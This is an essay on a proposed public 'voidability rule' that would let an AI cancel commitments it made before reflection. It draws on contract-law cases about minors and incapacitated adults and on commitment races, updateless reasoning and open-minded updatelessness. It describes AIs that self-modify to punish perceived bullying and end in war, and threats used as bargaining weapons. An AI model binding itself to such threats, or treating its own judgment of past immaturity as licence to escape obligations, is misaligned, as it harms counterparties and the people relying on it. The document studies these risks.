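# A publicly known rule that lets an AI void commitments it made before reflection

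## Why an AI might need a way out of its early commitments

A voidability rule states which of an AI system's early commitments the system may later cancel, when, and on what terms. The system announces the rule publicly, early in its existence. The idea comes from contract law, where a minor may cancel many contracts that would bind an adult. Lawyers call such a contract voidable, meaning that it binds unless the protected party cancels it, unlike a void contract, which never binds.

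An AI might need a similar right because it may gain the ability to bind itself before it has thought carefully about bargaining, decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose), or its own values. On reflection it may regret some of its early promises and threats, but if they are fully binding, it cannot take them back. Nobody seems to have published a proposal for a voidability rule under this name. The idea draws on contract law, game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose), and work on updateless agents.

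### Why anyone would want fewer options

An agent makes a commitment when it restricts now what it will do later, in order to influence what others do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) counts an agent as committed if going back would be impossible or would hurt it significantly. A commitment is credible when other agents expect the committed agent to carry it out. An agent might commit itself without anyone knowing, and gain nothing, or it might convince everyone that it is committed when it isn't.

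The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws their steering wheel out of the window, they can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a fatal crash. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) expects commitment to give the same advantage in everyday settings. If two people want different restaurants or different suppliers, the one whose AI assistant can credibly commit gets their way. Because many companies will be selling assistants, this could lead to an arms race over the ability to commit.

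The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of this logic in the 1950s. In one of his examples, a seller knows that a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so he is telling the truth when he says that $16,000 is his limit. The seller must accept that price or lose the sale. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives this work much of the credit for the later development of game theory, because the dominant models of the 1950s had assumed that people could bind themselves to threats and promises.

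The commitments described so far are used as weapons, but commitments also make trade possible. Textbooks list the right to sue and the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, explains why a corporation would want the second, writing that "the right to be sued is the power to accept a commitment". A lender will not lend to a firm that no court can reach, and a supplier will not ship to it on credit. Once sued, the firm would prefer to be immune, but with that immunity it would never have got the loan.

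### Parfit's hitchhiker and updateless reasoning

The lawsuit works because somebody outside the firm enforces the promise. The usual test case for a promise that nobody will enforce is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. The entry *Parfit’s Hitchhiker* in the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, tells it roughly like this. A man is dying of thirst in the desert when a driver stops. The driver is perfectly selfish and reads faces so well that nobody can fool him. He offers a ride to town in return for $100 from a cash machine on arrival. The hitchhiker is perfectly selfish too, and he already knows that he won't pay, because paying will gain him nothing once he is in town. He says yes anyway, but the driver sees the lie and leaves him in the desert.

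The two best-known theories of rational choice both leave him in the desert. Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the act with the best effects, and nothing the hitchhiker does in town can put him back in the desert, so he has no reason to pay. Under evidential decision theory, an agent picks the act that would be the best news, and as Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out, a man who can already see the town gets no further good news about his rescue by paying. Functional decision theory, which comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, leads to a different result. In the desert, the hitchhiker predicts whether he will pay by running a model of his own decision procedure. If that procedure pays in town, the model pays too, so he can truthfully say he will pay, and he is rescued.

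Updateless reasoning generalises the lesson. An updateless agent chooses a policy, a complete plan for every situation it might meet, by asking which policy looks best from an earlier standpoint. It then follows that policy even if it later learns that one of the steps will leave it worse off. Suppose the hitchhiker values his life at $1,000,000 and the fare is $1,000. Judged from the desert, the policy of paying is worth $999,000 and the policy of not paying is worth nothing. Once he is in town, paying costs $1,000 and gains him nothing, but an updateless agent pays anyway because it doesn't redo the comparison there.

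An updateless agent doesn't have to remove its other options to commit itself, because sticking to its plan is part of how it makes decisions. This is useful as long as the plan is good. The plan depends on the agent's prior, the probabilities it assigned before seeing the evidence, and on what it had thought of by then. The man in the desert understands his situation well, but an agent that became updateless while it was confused would carry out a confused plan just as faithfully.

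### Commitment races

The best-known explanation of why an agent would commit itself while confused, instead of waiting, comes from *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019). It concerns agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and give no weight to history, such as whether somebody's earlier bad behaviour produced their current options. Kokotajlo calls these agents consequentialists, in a narrower sense than moral philosophers use.

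Agents of this kind threaten whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless they fear for their reputation. When two of them meet, whichever commits first wins, because the other treats that commitment as fixed and makes the best of it. Each therefore wants to commit early, which here means before learning of the other's commitment and has little to do with clock time. This makes studying the other side a risk. More thought would lead to better commitments, and the agents would be better off as a group if they all thought longer, but each one does better individually by committing before it has learned too much.

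The danger is that each side commits without knowing what the other has committed to. Schelling described a small version in which two people bargain by letter, each signs a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives, and there is no sale. *The Commitment Races problem* gives a larger one. Two AIs think briefly about game theory, and each modifies itself to punish heavily anyone who bullies it, but they define bullying slightly differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other defines it as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

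Two reasonable standards can conflict, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two AIs have 100 units of a resource to divide, and the second can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each AI 50, because that division maximizes the product of their shares. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides the resource in proportion to the most each could have hoped for, which is 100 for the first and 50 for the second, so they get about 67 and 33. If the first AI has adopted Kalai-Smorodinsky and the second has adopted Nash, the first will ask for about 67 and the second for 50, and each will see the other's modest, principled request as attempted extortion. They conflict because both committed to a standard too soon, in a way that left no room for learning that another was also reasonable, and not because either is greedy or stupid.

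Going updateless makes early commitment riskier because, as Kokotajlo's post puts it, this amounts to making a whole bunch of commitments at once. When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was later glad that he had no way to bind himself. An AI that can edit its own code might have a way. He also uses this point to answer the objection that threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that an AI could bind itself more thoroughly than a person can, that others could more easily verify that it had done so, and that some AIs would be hard to retaliate against.

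The post describes its claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, and ends by saying its author isn't certain the problem is a big one. But the general worry has spread beyond its original audience. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists commitment races among the dangers of giving AI agents the power to bind themselves. Alongside them it mentions the Soviet "Dead Hand", a largely irrevocable system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership could no longer give the order. It recommends research into AI systems that can renegotiate commitments fairly and openly when circumstances change.

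### Would a clever enough agent race at all?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) argues that the problem goes away for an artificial superintelligence (ASI). The post considers acausal trade, in which agents who may never meet influence each other by predicting or simulating each other. An agent has to commit before it looks at the other side's commitment, and before its own deliberations become too large for anyone else to simulate the outcome. The post argues that neither deadline is pressing. An agent that doesn't want the other side to influence it can decline to simulate the other side until it has made up its mind.

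Both sides then commit without knowing what the other has committed to, and the post argues that a small mismatch needn't be catastrophic. Suppose each side claims 51% of a pie. Each commits to destroy whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half a point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51. Each punishment triggers more punishment, but the shares converge. If both end up with a share *x*, then *x* = 49 − ½(51 − *x*), which gives *x* = 47. The two-point overlap has led them to destroy six points of the pie, which is wasteful but far less destructive than war.

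This is reassuring only while the overlap stays small. Under the same rule, two sides that each claim 60% end up with 20% each, and two sides that each claim two thirds destroy the whole pie. The post concedes that a terrible guess would destroy much more than a small overlap does, and it relies on superintelligent agents to guess well.

In a note dated 13 April, the author gave the solution a 75% chance of working. The doubt was that an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately and so let the other side influence it. By 16 April the author had found a flaw that might be fatal. Consider an agent that makes a demand and responds to nothing, like a rock with an ultimatum attached. A sensible agent might add an exception to its policy and yield to any rock that became a rock before it could have known about the exception. By the post's own assumptions, the exception has no downside,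 since it can't have tempted anyone to become a rock, and it avoids a pointless conflict. But if sensible agents reason this way, an agent can win by becoming a rock before it learns of the exception, so agents again have a reason to race to commit. The author still defended the narrower claim that the scheme keeps a small overlap from escalating.

A commenter under the post offered a different defence, which the author came to think might be better. Refusing an unfair demand punishes the earlier decision to make it, even if the demand now comes from a rock. The refusal needn't be certain. If we're dividing $10 and I think $5 is fair, I can accept a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below five in six. The demander then expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better to ask for half.

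I find this the most promising of the replies, but it deters only agents whose choices depend in some way on the expected refusal, and it doesn't tell anyone what is fair. In the 100-unit example, an AI that thinks 50 is fair would refuse a take-it-or-leave-it demand for 67 about a quarter of the time. That is much better than war, but each refusal leaves both agents with nothing, even though both meant well.

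The optimists' case is also limited to agents that are already very wise. To the objection that no AI would be so stupid, Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit falls on an AI early, when it may be less wise than we are in the ways that matter. Handling commitments well later doesn't help a superintelligence that is still bound by a bad one it made early on. All of this rests on thought experiments, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* described agents with real commitment powers as not yet widespread. I think the risk is plausible but unproven, which seems enough to justify a safeguard if there is one with few drawbacks.

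### What the rule would say

The AI's early commitments bind it for the time being. Once it has matured, it has a limited period in which it may cancel any that it was not competent to judge at the time, provided that it gives back what it got in return. It must keep any commitment it confirms after maturing. The AI announces these terms publicly before it commits to anything, so that every counterparty (anyone who receives its promises or threats, or acts on a prediction of them) knows them.

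To turn this into something usable, whoever drafts the rule has to fill in six blanks.

- The trigger is the finding that allows the AI to cancel. It might be that the AI lacked the capacity to judge the commitment, or that it had never conceived of some possibility that mattered, as with the AI that hadn't thought of a rival standard of fairness. Mere regret won't do, since hardly anyone enjoys paying once the ride is over.
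- The judge is whoever decides that the trigger has occurred. This could be the AI itself, its developer, a court or some other third party. An AI ruling on its own past immaturity has an obvious interest in the answer.
- The time window fixes when the right to cancel opens and when it lapses.
- The scope says which commitments the rule covers: promises, threats, bargaining positions, or something as sweeping as a decision to become updateless.
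- Restitution is the return of what the AI received under the commitment, or of its value.
- Ratification is the AI's confirmation of a commitment after it has matured, which ends the right to cancel.

If the rule had the right entries, it would have let at least one of the two AIs in Kokotajlo's story cancel its vow to punish. When it met its counterpart, that AI could have pointed to a standard of fairness it had never considered, voided the vow, and started talking.

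The AI's right to void its early commitments weakens them from the start, because everyone knows about it. Schelling observes that an available "out" weakens a commitment, to the disadvantage of the party that made it, and that visible loopholes make a threat less credible. A publicly known voidability rule is such a loophole. Even the house buyer's bet has this weakness, since the seller can pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and the bargaining then resumes where it left off.

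The rule also weakens promises. The hitchhiker is dehydrated, frightened and alone, and would agree to almost anything. He therefore has a very strong claim that he was in no condition to judge a bargain, which is what triggers the rule. If the driver knows the rule and expects the hitchhiker to use it to avoid paying for the ride, the driver has the same reason to drive away as when the hitchhiker was lying.

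## How the law lets minors and incapacitated people void contracts

Contract law has long dealt with the driver's problem. A car dealer who sells to a sixteen-year-old may have to take the car back and return the money, so the dealer has a reason to refuse the sale. Courts and legislatures have spent centuries deciding who should have the right to cancel, how long that right should last, and what the other side should get back. US lawyers often start from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's summary of contract law. It has no legal force of its own, but courts can adopt its rules.

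The right to cancel a contract mainly protects minors and adults with a serious mental impairment. The right is weaker for people who were drunk when they agreed. According to USLegal, they can cancel only if the other party knew or had reason to know how impaired they were, and courts rarely show them much sympathy.

### Void and voidable

In March 2001 Patricia Speleos, a woman in her eighties, leased a house in Washington, D.C. to Bryant and Sheillia Banks for $500 a month, with an option to buy it for $50,000. A judge later found that Speleos lacked mental capacity and voided seven property transfers she had made in the same month as the lease, but never ruled on the lease itself. Years later a company called 718 Associates, which had acquired the house after buying a tax claim on it, tried to evict the Bankses. It argued that the lease was void because Speleos had been incapacitated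 when she signed it.

Speleos was dead by then, and evicting her tenants would not have helped her. But an 1892 precedent favored the company, because it made the contracts of incapacitated people void, and anyone can object that a void contract isn't binding. In *Hernandez v. Banks* (2013), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals overruled that precedent and joined the majority of American courts, which treat such contracts as voidable. Only the incapacitated person or a representative can cancel a voidable contract, and only if cancelling it would be fair. The trial court had found that nobody cancelled the lease on Speleos's behalf.

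A void contract binds neither party, so the other party can back out even after the incapacitated person has performed. If an AI's early commitments were void, a counterparty could accept the AI's work and then decline to pay for it. A voidable contract lets only the minor or incapacitated person back out. In LawShelf's example, a seventeen-year-old signs with the Boston Red Sox for three years and $5 million. He can decide not to play, but if he wants to play, the team has to honour the contract.

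The British Parliament chose the harsher option in 1874, when the Infants Relief Act (reproduced in the Irish Statute Book) made minors' loans and most of their purchases of goods "absolutely void". The Act also made an adult's promise to pay a debt from childhood unenforceable, though the adult could still choose to pay it.

In 1833, Tennessee's courts treated a minor's contract as void if it harmed him, valid if it benefited him, and voidable if its value was uncertain. They later gave this up, as the Supreme Court of Tennessee recounts in *Dodson v. Shrader* (1992), and let the minor decide whether to keep the contract once he was old enough. He can even keep a plainly bad contract if he feels morally obliged to. An AI has good reason to copy this approach. The safeguard is based on the assumption that the AI's later judgment will be better than its earlier judgment, and a list of bad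 commitments drawn up at the start would rely on the earlier judgment.

The law also needs a default for when the protected person does nothing. *Incapacity* (McKendrick, 2022) describes both possible defaults in English law. A minor's contract to buy shares or an interest in land is binding unless the minor disclaims it, but most other contracts don't bind the minor unless he ratifies them after coming of age. The voidability rule in the previous section uses the first default, so an AI that never reviews its early commitments stays bound by all of them. For an AI that has made thousands of small commitments, this default might matter more than the trigger.

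### How the right to cancel ends

An English minor can cancel a contract until the age of eighteen or within a reasonable time afterwards. American law also gives minors a reasonable time after majority. This extra period is needed because a person who has just come of age hasn't yet had a chance to review their old contracts as an adult.

Ratification can end the right sooner. Any sign that the new adult regards the bargain as binding is enough, according to *Ratification*, a section of Williston's *Treatise on the Law of Contracts*. Someone who bought goods as a minor loses the right to cancel if, after coming of age, they sell the goods, use them, or merely keep them for an unreasonable time. William Herbert Page, in *Nature And Effect Of Ratification*, describes ratification as a choice between two rights the person already holds. Ratification isn't a new contract, so the other party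 needn't offer anything new in return.

If continued use of a contract's benefits counts as ratification, an AI could easily ratify by accident. For example, an AI that obtained computing power under an early contract and kept running on it after maturing would be permanently bound, even if it had never reconsidered the terms. The rule could require explicit confirmation instead, but then an AI could use the benefits for as long as they suited it and cancel when payment became inconvenient. A sensible compromise would be to count continued use as ratification only after a fixed period for review.

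A minor can't ratify a contract while still a minor because, as Page explains in *Ratification Who Can Ratify*, the ratification would be no more binding than the original contract. The same logic applies to an immature AI that tries to reassure a counterparty by promising never to use its right to void. That promise is also an early commitment, so the AI could void it later. If such promises were binding, the safeguard would be worthless because every counterparty would ask for one.

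### What the minor has to give back

In July 1973 James Halbman, a minor, agreed to buy a 1968 Oldsmobile for $1,250 from Michael Lemke, the manager of the service station where Halbman worked. He paid $1,000 in cash and was to pay the rest at $25 a week. About five weeks later, when he had paid $1,100, a connecting rod in the engine broke. A garage repaired the car for $637.40. Halbman didn't pay the bill, and in October he cancelled the purchase and asked for his money back. The garage eventually removed the engine and transmission to cover the unpaid bill, and vandals ruined the rest of the car.

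Lemke wanted compensation for the damage equal to the repair bill, which would have left Halbman with $462.60. In *Halbman v. Lemke* (1980), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin refused, and Halbman recovered the full $1,100. He had to return whatever he still had of the car, but he didn't have to pay for the value it had lost. The court reasoned that making him pay would bind him to part of a deal that the law allowed him to escape. It made exceptions for minors who misrepresent themselves or wrongfully damage the property, and left any broader reform to the legislature.

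A similar dispute ended differently in Tennessee twelve years later. Joseph Dodson was sixteen when he bought a used pick-up truck from Burns and Mary Shrader for $4,900. Nobody asked his age, and Burns Shrader thought he was eighteen or nineteen. After nine months, a mechanic told Dodson that the engine probably had a burnt valve. He kept driving the truck, and the engine blew up a month later. He parked it in his parents' front yard and asked for a full refund. While the case was pending, a hit-and-run driver struck the truck, and by the time of the trial it was worth only $500, according to Shrader.

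The lower courts ordered a full refund, though the trial judge did so reluctantly. The Supreme Court of Tennessee changed the rule so that if the contract was fair and the seller took no advantage of the minor, the seller can keep reasonable compensation for use, depreciation, and damage the minor caused deliberately or carelessly. If the seller cheated or pressured the minor, the minor still gets everything back. The court sent the case back for a trial on the facts, including who should bear the cost of the hit-and-run. If Dodson had borne the whole loss of value, he would have recovered about $500 on Shrader's figures, compared with $4,900 under the Wisconsin approach.

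American courts differ on what a minor owes after voiding a contract. New Hampshire makes him pay for any benefit he received, while a New Jersey court required a minor to restore the seller to his original position, even if that meant handing over the proceeds of a resale. In England, a minor who had bought shares could cancel the purchase but couldn't recover her money, because the shares had some value. Another English minor obtained a £400 loan by lying about his age, and the court let him keep the money. McKendrick explains that making him repay it would in effect have enforced the loan.

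When a minor borrows money, full restitution is nearly the same as full performance. Requiring full restitution therefore makes the right to cancel worth little, while requiring less leaves the lender with little. No choice of wording will remove this trade-off, which affects what counterparties will charge.

Tennessee's rule looks like the better model for an AI, because much of what an AI would receive under a commitment is harder to return than a broken truck. A counterparty might reveal a trade secret, turn down a rival offer, or perform a service. Under Wisconsin's approach, the AI would owe nothing for these because it couldn't hand them back. Tennessee's approach could be extended to make the AI pay for their value, as long as the counterparty had dealt fairly. This would give the counterparty a reason to deal fairly with an AI that couldn't yet judge the deal well.

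### A fixed age or a judgment in each case

The law lets minors void contracts because of their age, whatever their individual competence. *Infants*, a chapter of an old contracts treatise, concedes that some people under 21, then the age of majority, were far more capable of making good contracts than many people over it. It defends the limit because children need protection and the law can provide it only by choosing some arbitrary age and sticking to it. The results can look silly. In *Kiefer v. Fred Howe*, a Wisconsin case from 1968, the court remarked that the state considered people mature enough to drive a car at sixteen, but not to buy one without protection until 21.

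The law has no such line for adults, except where a court has already declared someone incompetent. CALI's *Incapacity Defenses* describes contracts that person makes afterward as void. In other cases, somebody has to examine the person's state of mind when they signed.

*Ortelere v. Teachers' Retirement Board*, decided by the New York Court of Appeals in 1969, shows how hard this can be. Grace Ortelere had taught in New York City's schools since 1924. In March 1964 she had a nervous breakdown, and a psychiatrist diagnosed a psychosis with severe depression. Her husband gave up his job as an electrician to look after her. On 11 February 1965, while still under treatment, she applied to retire and chose the largest pension available, about $450 a month, with nothing payable after her death. An option she had chosen years earlier would have paid $375 a month and given her husband whatever remained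 of her pension reserve if she died early. She died less than two months after applying. Under her new choice, her husband would get none of the $62,165 in the reserve.

Ortelere had understood what she was choosing. Three days before she applied, she sent the retirement board a letter with eight detailed questions about her options. She was competent under the traditional test, which was whether a person could understand the transaction. The majority thought this test rested on outdated psychology, since an ill person may understand a choice and still be unable to control what they do. It ordered a new trial under a broader test, but required a medically classified psychosis because a looser standard would leave few contracts safe from challenge on psychological grounds.

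The dissenting judge found nothing irrational in the choice. The couple had to live on her pension, the larger option paid 20% more, and nothing in the record suggested she knew she had little time left. If she had lived another twenty years, her decision might have looked prudent. The majority had other evidence of her illness, but it also relied on the foolishness of the choice, which is hard to judge without thinking of how things turned out.

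An AI might well resemble Ortelere more than it resembles a child. It could answer every question about a contract correctly and still not be ready to make it, because it hadn't worked out what it valued or had never considered some relevant possibility. A test of understanding would miss that kind of immaturity. A broader test might catch it, but would also tempt a mature AI to treat every commitment that turned out badly as evidence that it had been immature.

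A fixed line, such as a date or stage of development, would be much easier for counterparties to check than whether an AI had a specific incapacity. But the line would be hard to choose. Legislators who set the age of majority could draw on long experience of how people grow up, and nobody has comparable experience with AIs. An AI might also become competent in one area long before another. It seems best to combine the two tests by setting a date after which no new commitment is voidable. To void a commitment made before that date, the AI would have to show a specific incapacity. Counterparties would then at least know when the uncertainty ends.

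### What the other party knew

Dodson could cancel even though the seller thought he was an adult. English law treats incapacitated adults differently. *Imperial Loan v. Stone* (1892), the leading case, requires proof that the person was of unsound mind and that the other party knew it. *Hart v. O'Connor* (1985), an appeal from New Zealand to the Privy Council in London, applied the same principle to an 83-year-old farmer who had agreed to sell land at a price set by an independent valuer. The farmer was of unsound mind, but the buyer didn't know this and had behaved impeccably, so the sale stood. The Privy Council held that a contract made by a person of unsound mind who seems sane is judged by the same standards as anyone else's.

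McKendrick describes how the legal scholar Peter Birks explained why the law treats minors and incapacitated adults differently. Birks argued that if old people could cancel contracts whenever their minds turned out to have been failing, others would hesitate to deal with any old person, which would damage the credit and dignity of the great majority who are competent. He said minors don't need credit except for necessaries, roughly the things they need to live. McKendrick isn't fully persuaded, because if the law does too little to protect frail people, their children may take over their finances, which also takes away their independence. Scots law lets incapacitated adults recover what they gave up without showing that anyone knew of their condition.

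American law takes a middle position, requiring proof that the other party had reason to know of the illness only in some cases. The draft *Restatement* rule that the New York Court of Appeals quoted in Ortelere's case requires it when the ill person understood the deal but couldn't act reasonably. The retirement board met that condition because it knew or should have known about her medical leave. Even where no such proof is required, if the terms were fair and the other party didn't know of the illness, the right to cancel ends to the extent that performance or changed circumstances would make cancelling unjust.

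If a voidability rule is publicly announced, every counterparty has notice of it, so none can complain of being surprised by it. But a counterparty can know that an AI has a right to void some commitments without knowing that it was incapable of judging a particular one. Similarly, a lender may know that some old people have dementia without having any reason to suspect it in a particular customer.

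If general notice is enough, the knowledge requirement excludes nothing, because everyone knows about the rule and every early commitment meets it. The AI then loses the ability to deal with strangers who take it at face value, which Birks wanted to preserve for the elderly. If the rule instead requires specific knowledge, the AI could void a commitment only when the counterparty knew, or should have known, that the AI had missed something important. This would deter people from exploiting a young AI and leave honest counterparties fairly safe.

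The specific version would not help the two AIs in the previous section that vowed to punish bullying, though. Neither knew that the other defined bullying differently, so neither was exploiting the other's ignorance. A knowledge requirement would have kept both vows in force and led to the same war.

Birks suggested an alternative in which a person could also recover if the property had been sold for less than it was worth. New Zealand's courts had allowed something close to this before *Hart*, when a woman with advanced dementia offered her land to a neighbour for $15,000. He thought $17,000 would be fairer, and she accepted that offer. When he sued to enforce the sale, the judge found that an informed seller would have expected at least $24,000, and held that she could cancel although the neighbour hadn't known she was ill. This test works tolerably well for land, which has a market price.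 It's less useful when two AIs are dividing a resource that nobody sells and disagree about what division would be fair.

### How protected people can still do business

Critics usually argue that these doctrines hurt the people they protect. In Dodson's case, the Supreme Court of Tennessee said it would be intolerably burdensome for everyone if merchants couldn't deal safely with minors, many of whom earn their own money and spend it without supervision. The court also thought a full refund for a worn-out truck would teach young people to be dishonest. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin had already answered a similar argument, reasoning that minors need protection from their own improvidence and that making them pay for the damage leaves them bearing the cost of that improvidence.

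Neither court offered evidence of how often merchants turn minors away. The Shraders sold Dodson a truck without asking his age, at a time when Tennessee's courts would give a minor a full refund. Lemke sold a car to his own young employee. Two sales that ended in court can't show how common refusals are, but they suggest that the right to cancel doesn't deter every seller. Sellers may not know the law, or may expect that most minors won't use it.

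The former law on married women's contracts is better evidence that people can regard this kind of protection as a burden. At common law a married woman generally couldn't make contracts on her own account, and British legislation didn't finish removing the restrictions until 1949. A person who can't bind herself has trouble getting credit, as does a firm that nobody can sue, whatever the intention behind the rule. An AI that has to pay for its own computing or hire other agents would have similar trouble. Birks could say that minors rarely need credit because adults usually provide for them, but an AI meant to operate independently is less likely to have someone providing for it.

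The law reduces the damage in several ways, the oldest of which is to hold protected people to contracts for necessaries. In the United States these include medical care, shelter and food, according to LawShelf. English law defines necessary goods as those suited to the minor's condition in life and actual needs at the time, so goods that are necessary for a rich child may not be for a poor one. It also holds minors to employment contracts that benefit them, though not to oppressive ones. Adults who lack capacity must pay a reasonable price for necessary goods and services.

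This last rule would get Parfit's hitchhiker out of the desert. Suppose he was too dehydrated to judge the bargain. He could escape any extravagant fare he had agreed to, but he would still owe a reasonable price because the ride was a necessity. If that price covers the driver's trouble, and the driver expects somebody to enforce it, even a perfectly selfish driver will stop. The rule gives up some protection to keep the hitchhiker alive, which he would surely prefer. A voidability rule could include a similar exception for whatever an AI needs to keep operating, such as computing power at a market rate.

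A landlord or lender can also ask a parent to co-sign, so that an adult has to pay if the minor cancels. An AI's developer could co-sign for the AI in the same way. This would reassure counterparties without forcing the AI to keep a promise it had been too immature to make. But the developer would have to pay for the AI's mistakes, and would probably want a veto over its larger commitments.

Courts can also remove a minor's right to cancel in advance, by approving the contract. Under the Tennessee Code's *Disaffirmance of approved contract on ground of minority*, once the appropriate court has approved certain contracts, the minor can't cancel them on the ground of age, before or after reaching adulthood. Minors can't waive their own protection, but the court can remove it because someone with adult judgment has examined the contract. An AI has no such court at present, but an outside reviewer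 whom both sides trust could examine an important commitment when the AI makes it and, if it is sound, declare it fully binding. The AI would keep the right to void its other commitments.

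## Whether an updateless agent can include the rule in its policy

An updateless agent keeps to its plan even when a step turns out to be bad for it, which is why other agents can rely on it. It can still have a right to cancel if its plan includes that right from the start. For example, if the plan is "do C unless E happens", an agent that cancels C when E happens is keeping to its plan.

An updateless agent can still respond to what it learns, but it responds in the way that seemed best beforehand. For example, it can plan to press a red button if a red light comes on and a blue button if a blue light comes on, and it then has to look at the light to follow the plan. An AI can therefore be updateless and have a voidability rule, as long as the policy with the rule looked better from the earlier standpoint than the policy without it. Many exceptions fail this test because they make other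 agents unwilling to make agreements with the AI.

### Exceptions that cost the hitchhiker his rescue

Suppose the hitchhiker plans to pay the driver unless paying would leave him worse off. Once he is in town, paying always leaves him worse off, so the exception always applies. The driver foresees this and does not rescue him. Such an exception is outcome-based, because it depends on how the commitment has turned out for the agent.

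A competence-based exception depends on how the agent came to make the commitment. Suppose the hitchhiker plans to pay unless a clear-headed person in his place would have refused the deal. A clear-headed person dying of thirst would accept, so the exception doesn't apply, and the driver picks him up. Now suppose the heat has confused him so badly that he offers $1,000 for a ride to a petrol station a hundred metres away. A clear-headed person would walk, so the exception applies. The driver foresees that he won't be paid and drives off, but the hitchhiker was better off without the ride. As long as the driver can tell when the exception applies, the hitchhiker loses only deals he should have avoided. If the driver has to guess, he will want compensation for the risk of not being paid.

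The AI should be able to void a commitment only if it lacked some capacity and a more capable agent in the same position would not have made the commitment. If incapacity alone were enough, the thirsty hitchhiker could still avoid paying his fare. The imagined agent must also know no more than the AI did about how things would turn out. Otherwise the outcome could be treated as evidence of incompetence, a risk that also arose in Grace Ortelere's pension case.

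An agent that foresees its own outcome-based exception can't make the promise sincerely. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, explains why with a story adapted from David Hume. Two farmers will both do better if they help each other harvest. One crop will be ready next week and the other a week later. The farmer with the early crop is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning his neighbour's help. If he always does whatever will be best for him from that moment on, he knows he won't return it. He can't sincerely say that he will, and he is a poor liar, so both farmers harvest alone.

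Gauthier considers the objection that the weight of a reason can change over time. The farmer can treat his reason to keep his word as decisive when he gives it, because the whole exchange leaves him better off, and then treat the burden of the work as decisive when the time comes to help, because helping no longer benefits him. But the farmer knows this in advance. If he expects the burden of the work to decide what he does in a fortnight, he can't believe now that he will help.

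A milder outcome-based exception might seem to avoid the problem. The farmer could keep every commitment that has done him more good than harm overall. He would return the help, because he gained more from getting his own crop in than he will lose by helping with his neighbour's harvest. By the same test, the hitchhiker would pay for his ride. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) describes Gauthier as having moved to a similar test, under which an agent need not stick to a disposition that it knows has failed to make its life go better.

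The test fails when a commitment is a gamble, in which the AI accepts a loss in some circumstances to gain in others. Many of an AI's commitments will be gambles, and others must be able to rely on the AI to keep them when it loses. An insurer that could cancel every policy that had lost it money would have no customers, even if it honored the rest.

Parfit complains that the test is too strict. He imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb, so the other makes himself ignore threats. This works until the bomber, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If ignoring threats has already saved the islander's life once, the disposition has done him more good than harm, so the test requires him to keep the coconut and die. A looser test would let him drop any disposition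 that no longer benefits him. He could then hand over the coconut, but the farmer could also leave for Florida without helping, because being trustworthy benefits the farmer while he is negotiating but not once his own crop is in.

A competence-based exception wouldn't save the islander, because he understood the risk when he decided to ignore threats and was simply unlucky. Parfit thinks it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. An updateless agent has to reject that view, because in Parfit's examples other agents can see what it is going to do. A voidability rule that is safe to combine with updateless reasoning protects an AI from commitments it judged badly, but not from a bet it judged well and lost.

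### Open-minded updatelessness

A young AI may judge badly because some relevant possibility has never occurred to it. Somebody learning a board game may be unaware of a crucial rule until another player invokes it. Until then, they have no opinion about the rule, which is different from thinking it unlikely. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), consider what an updateless agent should do when it becomes aware of new possibilities. They worry that commitment races will push early AIs into becoming updateless before those AIs have thought of everything that matters.

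A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and carries on with its plan. This makes it consistent over time, but the plan may be very bad if it left out something important. The plan may even become impossible to follow if the agent discovers a rule that forbids the planned move.

An open-minded agent works out what probabilities it should have assigned at the outset if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then switches to the policy that would have been best under those probabilities, among those still consistent with what it has done so far. Macé and colleagues call the main version of this "ex-ante optimal" because the agent looks for the plan that was best before anything happened.

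In ordinary updating, an agent sees evidence for or against a possibility it already had in mind and changes that possibility's probability. An open-minded agent instead rebuilds its starting point to include a new possibility, then plans from there as an updateless agent would. Macé and colleagues use a version of Chicken to show how much difference this makes.

### Alice and the driver she hadn't thought of

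In the game, a predictor moves first and either dares or swerves. Alice sees his move and then makes her own. The predictor foresees Alice's whole policy and chooses his best response to it. If she plans to dare whatever he does, he swerves to avoid a crash. If she plans to swerve when he dares, he dares. Alice scores 0 if he swerves and she dares, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash.

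Suppose there is a second type of predictor, who dares no matter what Alice plans. Macé and colleagues call this type "crazy", though it includes predictors who dare by mistake. They think a more realistic equivalent would be an opponent committed to a standard of fairness that Alice has never thought of. The two AIs that defined bullying differently are in this situation.

Let *p* be the probability that the predictor is crazy. If Alice always dares, a normal predictor swerves and a crazy one crashes into her, so her expected score is −10*p*. If she swerves whenever the predictor dares, both types dare and she scores −1 for certain. Swerving is better when *p* is greater than 1/10.

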